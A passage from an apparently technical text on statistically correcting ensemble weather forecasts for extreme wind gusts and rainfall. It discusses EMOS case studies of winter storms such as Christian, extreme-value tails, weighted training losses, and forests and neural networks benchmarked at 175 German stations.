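Pantillon, Lerch and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting wind gusts in winter storms using a calibrated convection-permitting ensemble*, tested EMOS on real gusts, using the German weather service's regional ensemble forecasts from 2011 to 2016. The ensemble's 2.8 km grid is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, and four global models supplied its starting states and the weather at its boundaries. For EMOS, they used a logistic distribution cut off at zero and fitted separate coefficients for each of 175 stations to the previous 100 days.

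Over the whole period, EMOS lowered the CRPS by 18 to 27%, depending on the month. It also lowered the Brier score for strong gusts by 25 to 40%, at thresholds from 15 to 35 m/s (54 to 126 km/h). A version with one set of coefficients for all stations lowered the Brier score by only about 5% at the higher thresholds, because it could not remove biases that differ between stations. On average, EMOS helped with strong gusts, as it did with rare events in the toy atmosphere. These averages include days when the ensemble forecast a gale that did not occur. Raw forecasts above 10 m/s were about 1 m/s too strong on average, so lowering them reduces false alarms.

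To pick out the worst storms, Pantillon and colleagues used a severity index that adds up

(gust / local 98th percentile − 1)³

over all stations where the day's strongest gust exceeded that percentile. A gust 20% above the percentile adds 0.008 and one 50% above it adds 0.125, so a few extreme gusts can outweigh many moderate ones. Ten winter storms scored at least 1. For each, they examined a forecast that started 12 to 15 hours before the peak.

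Pantillon and colleagues chose the storms by their observed gusts, so the forecaster's dilemma applies, and a shortfall across the ten storms is weak evidence against EMOS. The case studies are more useful because they show how the errors arose.

### Storm Christian

Christian, a small, violent storm, killed 19 people in five countries on 28 October 2013, including eight in Germany. Hewson (2014), in *Windstorms in northwest Europe in late 2013*, reports a gust of 53 m/s (191 km/h) on the Danish island of Als, the strongest ever measured in Denmark.

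Hewson attributes the most extreme winds to a probable sting jet. A sting jet is a stream of strong wind that descends rapidly from the cloud head, the hooked bank of cloud near the storm's centre. It reaches the ground in pulses and causes brief, very strong gusts, even inland. The more common cold jet flows around the storm at low level, and its gusts tend to weaken over land because nothing forces the fast air downwards. Researchers detected a sting jet with radar as Christian crossed southern England. Northern Germany had no such observations, but Pantillon and colleagues think both kinds of jet probably contributed there.

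The ensemble greatly underestimated the gusts at stations near the North Sea and the Baltic. Its members put the strongest winds over Denmark, but the analysis, the best estimate of what happened, had them over Germany. Some members had winds above 45 m/s at a height of about 1.5 km, so the model could produce a storm of this strength but placed it too far north. Pantillon and colleagues trace this error mainly to the global models, and also note that the storm passed close to the edge of the regional model's area.

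The displacement can't be the whole explanation, because the gusts were also too weak in the analysis. Pantillon, Lerch and colleagues took this as a sign that the model did not fully capture the storm's smaller-scale dynamics in an earlier conference abstract, *Predictability of Wind Gusts during Winter Storms in Central Europe* (2018). The model estimates gusts by adding an estimate of turbulence based on surface friction to the average wind, rather than simulating each gust. This formula may not suit air that descends from a cloud head.

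EMOS then made the forecast worse. The model usually overestimated gusts in this region, so EMOS lowered a forecast that was already too low. For example, if the raw forecast was 25 m/s, the actual gust was 35 m/s and EMOS subtracted a usual overestimate of 2 m/s, the error would grow from 10 to 12 m/s. After correction, Christian had by far the largest CRPS of the ten storms. The 100-day training window for Christian began around 20 July, so it covered mostly late summer and early autumn, when severe gales are uncommon.

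Five to six days before Christian, ECMWF's ensemble already indicated a possible major windstorm in northwest Europe. But the forecast that started at midday on 27 October predicted weaker gusts than the one before, and the next, 12 hours later, predicted stronger gusts again. For Xaver, a larger storm that December with no sign of a sting jet, the signal grew and then held steady. Before Christian, a forecaster had good reason to expect a dangerous storm but much less information about which stations would get the strongest gusts.

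### Niklas and Andrea

Niklas, on 31 March 2015, was the most severe of the ten storms, with an index of 12.0 compared with 5.1 for Christian. In the morning, the raw forecasts underestimated gusts in the mild air over western Germany, where they were strongest, and overestimated them in many other places. EMOS reduced these errors, partly because some were the usual biases at mountain and coastal stations. By the afternoon, when Niklas peaked and strong gusts were widespread, the raw forecasts were relatively good. EMOS did not improve them, because the remaining errors had no clear pattern.

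The forecast gusts for Andrea, on 5 January 2012, were too strong, whereas Christian's had been too weak. All the members kept strengthening the gusts, while the observed gusts peaked and then weakened behind a cold front with a line of heavy showers. EMOS's downward correction, which had made Christian's forecast worse, gave Andrea's the largest improvement of the ten storms, but the corrected gusts were still too strong.

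### A neural network on the same storms

Neural networks had performed best in a general comparison of gust methods at the 175 stations. In *Statistical Postprocessing of Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts using Machine Learning*, Schulz (2023) therefore tested a neural network and a new version of EMOS on the ten storms. Both methods predict the same kind of distribution, but the network uses many forecast variables besides gusts and learns from all stations together. For each storm, Schulz left out the year it occurred and trained on the other years. The new EMOS used several years of data from the same season instead of the previous 100 days.

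| Storm | Date | Severity index | Corrections clearly worse than the raw ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joachim | 16 Dec 2011 | 1.7 | Network |
| Andrea | 5 Jan 2012 | 2.1 | None reported |
| Christian | 28 Oct 2013 | 5.1 | Both versions of EMOS |
| Xaver | 5 Dec 2013 | 2.9 | 2018 EMOS |
| Gonzalo | 21 Oct 2014 | 2.5 | None reported |
| Elon | 9 Jan 2015 | 1.9 | None reported |
| Felix | 10 Jan 2015 | 2.6 | Both versions of EMOS |
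| Niklas | 31 Mar 2015 | 12.0 | 2023 EMOS |
| Ruzica | 8 Feb 2016 | 1.0 | None reported |
| Susanna | 9 Feb 2016 | 1.3 | Network |

The new EMOS failed on Christian too, so the short window full of summer weather was not the only cause. In almost every storm, EMOS lowered the forecasts by a nearly constant amount at all lead times. The network's correction varied, and as Christian and Niklas intensified, it raised the forecast gusts and avoided EMOS's failures in both storms.

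Averaged over the ten storms, the network improved CRPS over the raw ensemble by about 10 percentage points more than EMOS did, and the gap was widest when the storms were most intense. The network also widened its forecast ranges as the storms grew stronger, so the ranges still contained about the intended share of observations. The EMOS ranges widened only slightly and contained too few observations.

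In storms Joachim and Susanna, however, the network lowered gusts that the raw ensemble had forecast about right or too low, and it lowered them more than EMOS did. These failures were smaller than those of EMOS. Susanna was a small low that crossed Germany within a day, and the ensemble split into four groups, one for each global model, with different tracks and depths.

Schulz looked for the predictors behind the network's changing corrections but found no systematic effect. It is therefore unclear whether the network would adapt to another storm like Christian. For Christian, both methods were also trained on data that a forecaster in 2013 could not have had, from later years and Niklas itself. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Machine learning for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, likewise conclude that networks adapt better than EMOS to winter storms but leave room for improvement.

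### Signal strength in the two sets of results

In the toy atmosphere, the signal weakens as lead time grows. For the 1% event, the skill of EMOS with a slope fell from 0.87 to 0.65 and then to 0.29, but it stayed above that of the raw ensemble throughout. A weak signal limits how good a corrected forecast can be, but with stable errors and enough data, it did not make the correction harmful on average.

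A correction that improves forecasts on average can still fail in single cases, as in the earlier example of a bias that changes on the hottest days. If most gale forecasts are slightly too strong and a few are far too weak, lowering them all improves the average score but makes the few dangerous underestimates worse. Pantillon and colleagues looked for such cases, which Williams's averages would not reveal.

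To do better, a forecaster needs something that identifies those few cases in advance. EMOS uses only the mean and variance of the gust forecasts, and Christian evidently did not stand out by those two measures as a storm that needed an upward correction. The network's success suggests that other model output contained part of the missing signal, though the network's larger training set and more flexible fit may also have helped. Ten storms are too few to separate these explanations.

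Pantillon and colleagues recommend corrections that depend on the weather pattern and on the process that produces the gusts. For sting jets, there would be very little data to train such corrections. Schulz used an automatic method to classify the strong winds in the winter forecasts and, for each daily run and lead time, found only about 65 cases a year of cold jets, a class that includes sting jets, across all 175 stations. Many of those cases would come from the same few storms.

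## Adapting the correction to the tail

EMOS lacked the information it needed for Storm Christian. In other cases the predictors contain a usable signal, but the correction turns it into the wrong probability because ordinary days dominate the fit. Forecasters can then keep the same predictors and change how the correction handles the tail. The easiest way is to fit a separate regression for one warning level. The hardest is to use a new training loss for the whole distribution, which needs more data and tuning.

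### Forecasting the warning event directly

A forecaster who only has to decide whether to warn of gusts above 25 m/s does not need the whole distribution. Logistic regression estimates the chance of that one event:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with *s* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *cₖxₖ*

The forecaster codes each outcome in the training data as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood. The predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster doesn't have to assume a shape for the tail.

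The German weather service (DWD) built Ensemble-MOS, its post-processing system for severe weather, around this method. The system also covers events such as thunderstorms and fog, which the weather model does not forecast itself. As Hess describes it, Ensemble-MOS uses the ensemble's mean and spread as predictors instead of correcting each member. For severe gusts it works in three steps:

1. A linear regression at each station estimates the gust speed. The corrected mean wind has about 36% of the total weight, raw gust forecasts at and around the station about 22%, and the corrected gust speed of the previous hour 12%.
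2. A logistic regression pooled over all stations turns that speed into the chance of passing a warning threshold. There are eight thresholds, from 12.9 to 38.6 m/s (46 to 139 km/h).
3. A smooth function of lead time sets how steeply the chance rises with the forecast speed, so that the curve flattens steadily as the forecasts lose accuracy.

With Hess's coefficients, a corrected speed of 12 m/s gives a chance of about 10% that gusts will exceed 13.9 m/s one hour ahead, and 18% sixteen hours ahead. A corrected speed of 16 m/s gives about 95% and 90%, respectively.

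The ensemble spread was less useful than Hess expected. It is often too small and too steady to indicate the day's error, and for gusts and rain the size of the forecast already indicates much of the uncertainty. The selection procedure therefore often leaves the spread out. When it does, a few members that forecast a severe gale can raise the probability only by raising the ensemble mean, much as in an EMOS fit with a small *d*. Hess suggests adding ensemble quantiles as predictors, which would let the highest members count separately.

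Hess's tests support the system for moderate gusts. Over three months of data not used in the fit, the corrected speeds were nearly unbiased up to about 20 m/s, and the probabilities of exceeding 7.7 m/s were well calibrated at 18 stations. These results don't test the probabilities of exceeding 38.6 m/s, which are based mainly on data from coastal and mountain gales.

Ensemble-MOS was still in trial mode in 2020. DWD uses a second regression to combine Ensemble-MOS output with corrected forecasts from other models. Hess cites earlier work in which automated gust warnings from the combined product performed about as well as human forecasters. Primo and colleagues describe two DWD systems with the same purpose. WarnMOS gives probabilities for warning thresholds, and ModelMIX combines single model runs with several ensembles.

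Direct regression suits a service with a few fixed warning levels and enough pooled events for each predictor. Its main weakness is inconsistency. If the fitted curve for 30 m/s is flatter than the one for 25 m/s, at low enough forecast speeds the regression gives a higher probability of exceeding 30 m/s than of exceeding 25 m/s, which is impossible. Hess also warns that when neighbouring places belong to different station groups, a map can show stronger gusts in a valley than on the mountain beside it.

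### Recalibrating one probability

If a service's forecast probabilities for its warning level are too high or too low, it can use isotonic regression to map them to new ones without reversing their order.

| Forecast probability | Events in 100 cases | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 4 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 12 | 12% |

Events were rarer after forecasts of 10% than after forecasts of 5%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns each the combined frequency, 7 in 200.

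*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the calibration error of such a map approaches zero as the number of cases grows. It notes that Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the forecasts, has no such guarantee. But the proof applies to very large samples, and for rare events the top of the map depends on a handful of cases. Even if the cases are independent, the 12% in the last row is uncertain by about 3 percentage points, and the table doesn't show how to correct a forecast of 40%.

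The Australian heatwave service had the same difficulty when it used isotonic regression to correct forecast severity. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* extends the fitted curve with a straight line for forecasts beyond the training range. Such forecasts made up less than 0.2% of the total, but they would include the most severe heatwaves. In the 2023–24 season, the corrected forecasts for the sixth day were better than the raw forecasts for the second. This is a large gain for such a simple method, but it is averaged over the season, so it is little evidence of how well the straight line works.

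Wang and colleagues likewise found a one-threshold map competitive for users who need only that threshold, but the map does not correct how far the weather may go beyond it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) treats the chance of passing the threshold and the size of the excess separately. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of passing 38 °C and, if that happens, a 40% chance of passing 39.5 °C. If past cases show that these should be 6% and 30%, the corrected overall chance of passing 39.5 °C is 1.8% instead of 4%. The second correction can use only days above 38 °C, so it needs far more data than the first.

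Recalibrating the whole distribution is not a substitute for correcting the tail. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) tested leading methods on electricity prices and standard regression data, and found that they generally left forecasts of particular outcomes miscalibrated. The paper's proposed method does calibrate these forecasts, but this is guaranteed only on the data used to fit it.

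### Fitting an extreme-value tail

To forecast several high thresholds, or values above the record, forecasters need a formula for the tail. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. If *p* is the chance of passing a threshold, the chance of passing it by more than *y* is

*p* × (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape *ξ* sets how fast the probability falls. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *p* × e^(−*y*/*σ*). When *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold. The table uses a 5% chance of passing the threshold and a scale of 1.

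| Passes the threshold by more than | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.93% | 0.68% | 0.39% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.0016% |
| 6 | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0 |

Just above the threshold, where most of the data lie, the three tails are almost the same. At 4 units above the threshold, the largest probability is about 165 times the smallest. With 100 independent exceedances and a true shape near zero, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1. The usual 95% range then runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so a sample of that size is too small to rule out any of the three tails.

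For most common distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. A higher threshold therefore makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer cases for estimating *σ* and *ξ*.

One fixed tail for all days would give no warning of a particular storm, so the parameters have to depend on predictors. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, did this for daily peak gusts at Valkenburg in the Netherlands, using 3,104 days from 2001 to 2009. They used the related GEV distribution and let its location and scale depend on the day's mean wind, the variation of the wind and the heaviest rain. The location also depended on air pressure. They kept the shape constant because letting it vary makes all the estimates much less certain and usually brings little benefit.

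They compared the GEV distribution with predictors to a common engineering method that predicts the ratio of peak to mean wind with a log-normal distribution. At the 14 m/s threshold, the Brier skill scores relative to a GEV distribution without predictors were 0.69 for the GEV with predictors and 0.67 for the log-normal. At 25 m/s they were 0.55 and 0.24, so testing only at 14 m/s would have missed most of the difference.

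The predictors at Valkenburg were observations from the same day, so the scores measure how well the distribution fits, not how well the gusts could have been forecast. Even with these predictors, the GEV versions underestimated the largest 1% of errors, which occurred on days without strong mean wind. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir think this matters little, because strong gusts are very unlikely on such days. Still, the precursor signal was weak in these cases, and changing the shape of the tail cannot make up for that.

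In *Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression*, Velthoen, Cai and colleagues (2018) kept the tail's shape constant and forecast extreme Dutch rainfall more skilfully than the ensemble's upper member did. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), also working on Dutch rainfall, let both scale and shape vary in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*. For each day, they first estimate the rainfall amount that has a 20% chance of being exceeded. They then start with the same tail for every day and adjust it with many small decision trees. Each tree changes the scale and shape slightly to make the past excesses over those thresholds more probable.

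They fitted this to almost nine years of data at seven stations, with about 650 exceedances at each. The predictors were the season, plus the spread and highest member of ECMWF's rain ensemble at all seven stations. At six of the stations, season was the most important predictor of the shape, with heavier tails in summer and autumn.

A small change of shape can decide the warning level. Suppose the 20% threshold is 10 mm and the scale 6 mm. The amount with a 0.05% chance of being exceeded is

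10 + (6/*ξ*) × [(0.2/0.0005)^*ξ* − 1]

which gives 59 mm for a shape of 0.1 and 79 mm for a shape of 0.2. The Dutch weather service's rain thresholds are 50 mm in 24 hours for a yellow warning and 75 mm for an orange one.

Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues could let the tail's shape vary because they restricted it more than the scale, using simpler trees and smaller steps. Their variable tail fitted the excesses better than a constant one. On the wettest days at three stations, when 50 to 67 mm of rain fell, the amounts forecast to have a 0.05% chance of being exceeded were close to the orange level. This is encouraging, but they chose those days because of their heavy rain. Over nine years, a correct 0.05% amount should be exceeded only once or twice at each station, which is too seldom to check it.

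Fitting an extreme-value tail is worth the effort if users need probabilities well beyond the bulk of the data and there are hundreds of exceedances to fit. With fewer exceedances, using one shape parameter for a group of stations is safer.

### Giving the tail more weight in training

Forecasters can also keep EMOS and its distribution but change the score that the fit minimises. However, giving more weight to cases with extreme outcomes brings back the forecaster's dilemma by rewarding forecasts that overstate the chance of an extreme. Suppose the true chance is 10% and each ordinary case counts a quarter as much as an extreme one. The best forecast under the weighted score is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31%.

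Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, showed this with 48-hour wind forecasts for 124 UK stations. The weight they used in training increased with the observed wind speed. For winds above the local 90th percentile, the CRPS was 26% better than after an ordinary fit. But over all cases, the Brier score for exceeding that percentile was 18% worse, because the forecasts overestimated the probability of strong wind.

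The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this incentive. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues used it to fit EMOS to four groups of stations with similar wind climates, using 21 months of data, and tested the fits on the next 15 months. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the weighted score improved by about 1.3% on average and 2.5% at best. Tail calibration improved much more clearly, especially at higher thresholds. But the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.6% with a truncated normal distribution and 2.9% with a truncated logistic one.

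Two compromises recovered part of the loss. The first minimises

CRPS + *γ* × threshold-weighted CRPS

where *γ* sets the emphasis on the tail. With *γ* = 20, the truncated normal fit kept nearly all of the gain in the tail and lost only 1.6% in CRPS. The second averages the distributions from the ordinary and the weighted fit. A 60:40 average also kept most of the gain at a much smaller loss, and forecasters can change the proportions later without refitting. Averaging does widen the forecast, which is a drawback if it is already wide enough.

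Weighted training needs a lot of data because most cases show only that the threshold was not passed. Fitting to single stations hardly improved the weighted score, and a threshold at the 90th percentile needed more stations than one at the 80th. In an experiment with 1,000 artificial values, fitting with the ordinary CRPS gave a precise estimate of the distribution's centre but could not also identify the shape of the tail, whereas the threshold-weighted CRPS identified the shape well but not the centre.

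### Penalising a miscalibrated tail

A good threshold-weighted score does not guarantee a calibrated tail, because a forecast can make up for poor calibration by separating the cases better. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues therefore add the tail's calibration error to the loss:

CRPS + *γ* × tail miscalibration

The second term combines the two earlier checks of the tail in one number:

1. Sort the ranks of the training exceedances within their forecast tails.
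2. Divide them by the forecast-to-observed ratio.
3. Compare them with evenly spaced values and average the gaps.

For example, suppose the forecasts imply five exceedances but only four occur, with ranks of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Dividing the ranks by 1.25 gives 0.24, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.76. The evenly spaced values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the two sets differ by about 0.1 on average.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues tested the penalty on 72-hour wind forecasts for the same 124 stations, using a threshold of 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of the observations exceeded. They compared EMOS with two neural networks. One predicts the two parameters of a truncated normal distribution. The other is a generative model that produces a sample of 250 possible wind speeds and assumes no fixed distribution.

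With ordinary CRPS training, EMOS was well calibrated overall but its tail was too light. More flexible models did not solve the problem. Across 100 training runs of the neural network from different random starts, the CRPS hardly changed, but the tail ranged from reasonable to very poor. All 100 versions of the generative model were miscalibrated in the tail.

The table shows how the scores changed with *γ* = 5 when the added term was the penalty or the threshold-weighted CRPS. Positive numbers are improvements. For the two networks, the numbers compare averages over the 100 versions.

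| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative model | Penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative model | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

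The 187% looks worse than it is because EMOS had a small overall calibration error to begin with. In absolute terms, calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere. The 4.8% loss in CRPS is harder to justify. For the neural network, the penalty helped versions with a poor tail but slightly harmed some that were already good, so the average barely changed, though the 100 versions became more alike.

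The same *γ* does not give both terms the same emphasis, so the table is not a strict comparison. Still, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved tail calibration by 45 to 49% in all three models while barely worsening the CRPS, so it is the better term to try first. The threshold-weighted score itself improved by less than 0.5%, so the forecasts of strong wind became more reliable but hardly more accurate. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues had too little data to test much higher thresholds, and a wind of 12.5 m/s is well below the speed of a damaging gale.

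### Why the rest of the distribution can suffer

The trade-off is easiest to see when the forecast has only one adjustable number. Suppose the errors follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 m/s, but the forecaster fits a normal distribution centred on zero and can adjust only its standard deviation.

| Forecast distribution | Outcomes inside the middle 50% range | Forecast chance of an error above 5 m/s |
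|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1.63 m/s | 50% | 0.11% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.02 m/s | 59% | 0.67% |
| Logistic, scale 1 m/s | 50% | 0.67% |

The true chance of an error above 5 m/s is 0.67%. The first normal distribution is accurate in the middle but gives large errors too little probability. Widening it corrects the probability of exceeding 5 m/s, but the middle range then contains too many outcomes. No standard deviation fits both the middle and the tail, and a weighted loss or a penalty only changes where the misfit falls.

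The conflict disappears with the logistic distribution. The true distribution has the best expected CRPS, and its penalty is zero because it is calibrated both overall and in the tail, so adding the penalty does not change the best fit. This holds for any model that can represent the true distribution, given unlimited data. In a finite sample, even the true distribution gets a small penalty by chance, and trying to remove it means fitting noise. That may be why the penalty harmed some networks whose tails were already good.

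If improving the tail makes the middle clearly worse, another distribution is worth trying before a higher *γ*. Switching from a normal to a logistic distribution takes little work and may remove the conflict between the tail and the middle, which a new loss can only shift.

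## Machine-learning post-processing

EMOS uses only the ensemble's forecast of the variable it corrects. It assumes a linear relationship between that forecast and the outcome, and a distribution whose shape is chosen in advance. Machine-learning methods can relax all three restrictions. When the gust or rain forecast is a weak signal of the outcome, they help most if other model output contains information that the forecast lacks. But they also learn from past cases, so a shortage of extremes limits them too.

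### Forests of decision trees

A decision tree sorts past days by yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as whether the forecast rain exceeds 12 mm. At each step the computer picks the question that best separates high outcomes from low ones. The answers for a new forecast place it in one group of past days, and the outcomes in that group form the forecast distribution.

A quantile regression forest, which Maxime Taillardat and colleagues first applied to post-processing in 2016, grows many such trees. Each tree is trained on a random part of the data, and each split uses one of a random subset of the predictors. The forest averages the distributions from all the trees, as Rasp and Lerch (2018) explain in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*. The result resembles an analogue forecast, except that the training data determine which predictors are used to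 measure similarity between cases. The method does not assume a formula for the distribution or a linear relationship between the predictors and the forecast variable.

It also cannot forecast anything above the largest outcome in its training data. Five past days are enough to see why.

| Forecast rain (mm) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rain (mm) | 4 | 9 | 13 | 22 | 32 |

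Suppose one tree splits the days at a forecast of 12 mm and another at 17 mm, and the weather model forecasts 60 mm. The first tree groups this forecast with outcomes of 13, 22 and 32 mm, and the second with 22 and 32 mm. Averaging the two gives a 17% chance of 13 mm and a 42% chance each of 22 and 32 mm. The mean is 25 mm, and the chance of more than 32 mm is zero. A forecast of 26 mm would give the same distribution. A regression line through the five pairs does respond to the size of the forecast, but it would turn 60 mm into 78 mm, which may be much too high.

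Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, added a fitted tail, in work whose final version appeared in 2019. They fit an extended generalised Pareto distribution to the forest's output for the day. In its simplest form, the chance of an amount up to *x* is

[1 − (1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)]^*κ*

The part in square brackets is the generalised Pareto distribution, and the power *κ* adjusts the lower amounts. One curve covers both light and heavy rain, without a chosen threshold where the tail begins. With *κ* = 5, *σ* = 10 mm and *ξ* = 0.1, for example, the chance of more than 25 mm is 43%, close to the 42% from the two trees. But the chance of more than 32 mm is 27% instead of zero, and the chance of more than 60 mm is 4.5%.

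In tests on six-hour rainfall over France from 2012 to 2015, the forests with a fitted tail were calibrated, were competitive with analogues and EMOS, and seemed to add value for heavy rain. Météo-France, the French weather service, uses the method operationally. The tail solves only part of the problem, because forecasts of 26 and 60 mm still give the same forest output and therefore get the same fitted curve.

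### Boosting and regression networks

Boosting adds predictors to EMOS while keeping its distribution and linear equations. All coefficients start at zero, and each step slightly adjusts only the coefficient of the predictor that would most improve the fit. Stopping early leaves the coefficients of most of the useless predictors at zero, which limits overfitting.

Rasp and Lerch introduced the distributional regression network, which also keeps the EMOS distribution but uses a neural network to set its centre and spread. The predictors pass through layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum *s* of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as ln(1 + e^*s*), which is close to zero when *s* is very negative and close to *s* when *s* is large. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the CRPS.

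Suppose one node's output is near zero when the forecast wind 1.5 km up is well below 35 m/s, and about equal to the excess over 35 m/s when the wind is well above it. The network adds 0.3 times this output to the predicted gust. The node then adds practically nothing at 30 m/s and 3 m/s at 45 m/s, a bend that EMOS could not produce. At 60 m/s it adds 7.5 m/s, even if the strongest wind in the training data was 48 m/s. Such a network therefore extrapolates along a nearly straight line, with a slope that depends on a few of the strongest past cases.

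Neural-network post-processing usually trains one network on all stations together. Each station has a short list of numbers, learned along with the network's weights, that lets the network treat a summit differently from a valley. The network therefore trains on many more gales than a random forest or boosted EMOS model fitted to a single station.

### Quantiles and histograms

A Bernstein quantile network predicts a curve that gives the gust speed at every probability level, without assuming a fixed form for the distribution. Schulz and Lerch build this curve from 13 coefficients that must not decrease, so a higher level never gets a lower speed. They train the network on the levels from 1% to 99%. At the 90% level, the penalty for each metre per second of error is 0.9 if the prediction is too low and 0.1 if it is too high, which pushes the prediction towards the speed that gusts exceed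 10% of the time.

The last coefficient is the highest speed the forecast allows. It can change from day to day, but any gust above it has zero probability. Training also does not directly score levels above 99%, so the far tail depends mostly on the fit at lower levels.

A histogram network divides the range of wind speeds into bins and predicts a probability for each. Schulz and Lerch merged observed values into 20 bins because equal bins of 0.5 m/s gave physically inconsistent forecasts. The network cannot assign any probability to speeds above the upper edge of the top bin on any day.

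| Method | Restriction of EMOS that it relaxes | Forecast beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | Predictors, straight line and distribution | Zero probability above the largest past outcome |
| Forest with fitted tail | Predictors and straight line | Positive probability, but the same curve however high the forecast |
| Boosted EMOS | Predictors | Straight line, with the tail of the chosen distribution |
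| Distributional regression network | Predictors and straight line | Nearly straight line, with the tail of the chosen distribution |
| Bernstein quantile network | Predictors, straight line and distribution | Upper limit that varies from day to day |
| Histogram network | Predictors, straight line and distribution | Fixed upper limit |

### Eight methods at 175 stations

Schulz and Lerch compared these methods with three that use only the gust forecast. They used forecasts for 175 stations, up to 21 hours ahead, from the German weather service's regional ensemble. They trained the methods on data from December 2010 through 2015 and tested them on 2016. The ensemble has changed several times since then, so the study is now a historical benchmark, but few comparisons have covered so many methods on the same data. The intervals in the table should contain about 90.5% of the observations.

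| Method | Average CRPS (m/s) | Interval width (m/s) | Observations inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 2.85 | 48% |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 0.98 | 4.72 | 84% |
| Member-by-member correction | 0.97 | 6.10 | 91% |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 5.94 | 93% |
| Boosted EMOS | 0.88 | 5.24 | 91% |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.87 | 5.41 | 91% |
| Histogram network | 0.86 | 5.07 | 90% |
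| Distributional regression network | 0.84 | 5.05 | 91% |
| Bernstein quantile network | 0.84 | 4.94 | 90% |

The largest improvement in CRPS by far is from the raw ensemble to EMOS. The best networks lower the CRPS by another 0.11 m/s, or 12%, relative to EMOS. Boosted EMOS, which adds predictors but keeps the linear equations, achieves 0.07 m/s of that reduction, so roughly two-thirds of the gain comes with the extra predictors.

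Nonlinearity accounts for at most the other 0.04, and probably less, because the networks also pool the stations and average ten training runs. The forest is nonlinear too, but Schulz and Lerch fitted it separately at each station, and it beat boosted EMOS by only 0.01. This suggests that pooling accounts for a good part of the remainder, although forests and networks differ in other ways.

Lerch and colleagues tested EMOS on 12-hour gust forecasts from the CIENS dataset, changing only the predictors. With the gust forecast alone, the average CRPS was 0.972 m/s. It fell to 0.928 with a boosted but still linear version that had all 55 model variables available, and to 0.878 when averages and variations over the surrounding grid points were added. The total improvement was nearly 10%, with the centre of the forecast still a linear function of the predictors. Some of the largest improvements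 from the surrounding grid points came at stations on the North Sea coast, where the 55 local variables had not helped.

In the benchmark, forecast solar radiation at the surface was a useful extra predictor, and its importance changed over the day. After sunset the ground cools, turbulence dies down and gusts weaken, sometimes abruptly. The weather model handled this poorly, and its bias grew in the evening. The radiation forecast indicates when this evening error is about to occur, information that the gust forecast lacks.

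The evidence for strong gusts is thinner. Above 25 m/s (90 km/h), the raw ensemble was no better than climatology, while all eight correction methods kept some skill at every threshold tested. Above 30 m/s their skill fell, most of all for boosted EMOS and the forest. This may be because both methods choose among dozens of predictors using data from a single station, which include very few gusts that strong. The forest's upper limit cannot be the whole explanation, because boosted EMOS has no such limit.

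A network had the best CRPS at 162 of the 175 stations. Most of the other 13 lie in the mountains or on the coast, where local errors may favour a separate fit. The most severe gusts also occur there, so the method with the best average over all stations may not be the best for those places.

### Networks against an operational-style MOS

Primo and colleagues compared neural networks with ModelMIX, the German weather service's existing regression-based MOS system for ensembles, using forecasts for 2020. For gusts above 25 knots (46 km/h), ModelMIX beat EMOS and boosted EMOS, and the networks beat ModelMIX except in the first few hours of the forecast.

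ModelMIX had an advantage over the network in the first forecast hours because it also used the latest observations. Adding three recent gust measurements to the network's predictors made it slightly better than ModelMIX from the start, so the deficit had come from the missing observations and not from the method. The measurements made no difference at longer lead times.

The Brier score can show where the remaining gain came from, because it splits into

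reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency varies between cases with different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The careful forecaster in the earlier example, who gave 4% on some days and 0.25% on the rest, has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.0002 and an uncertainty of 0.0099. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0097.

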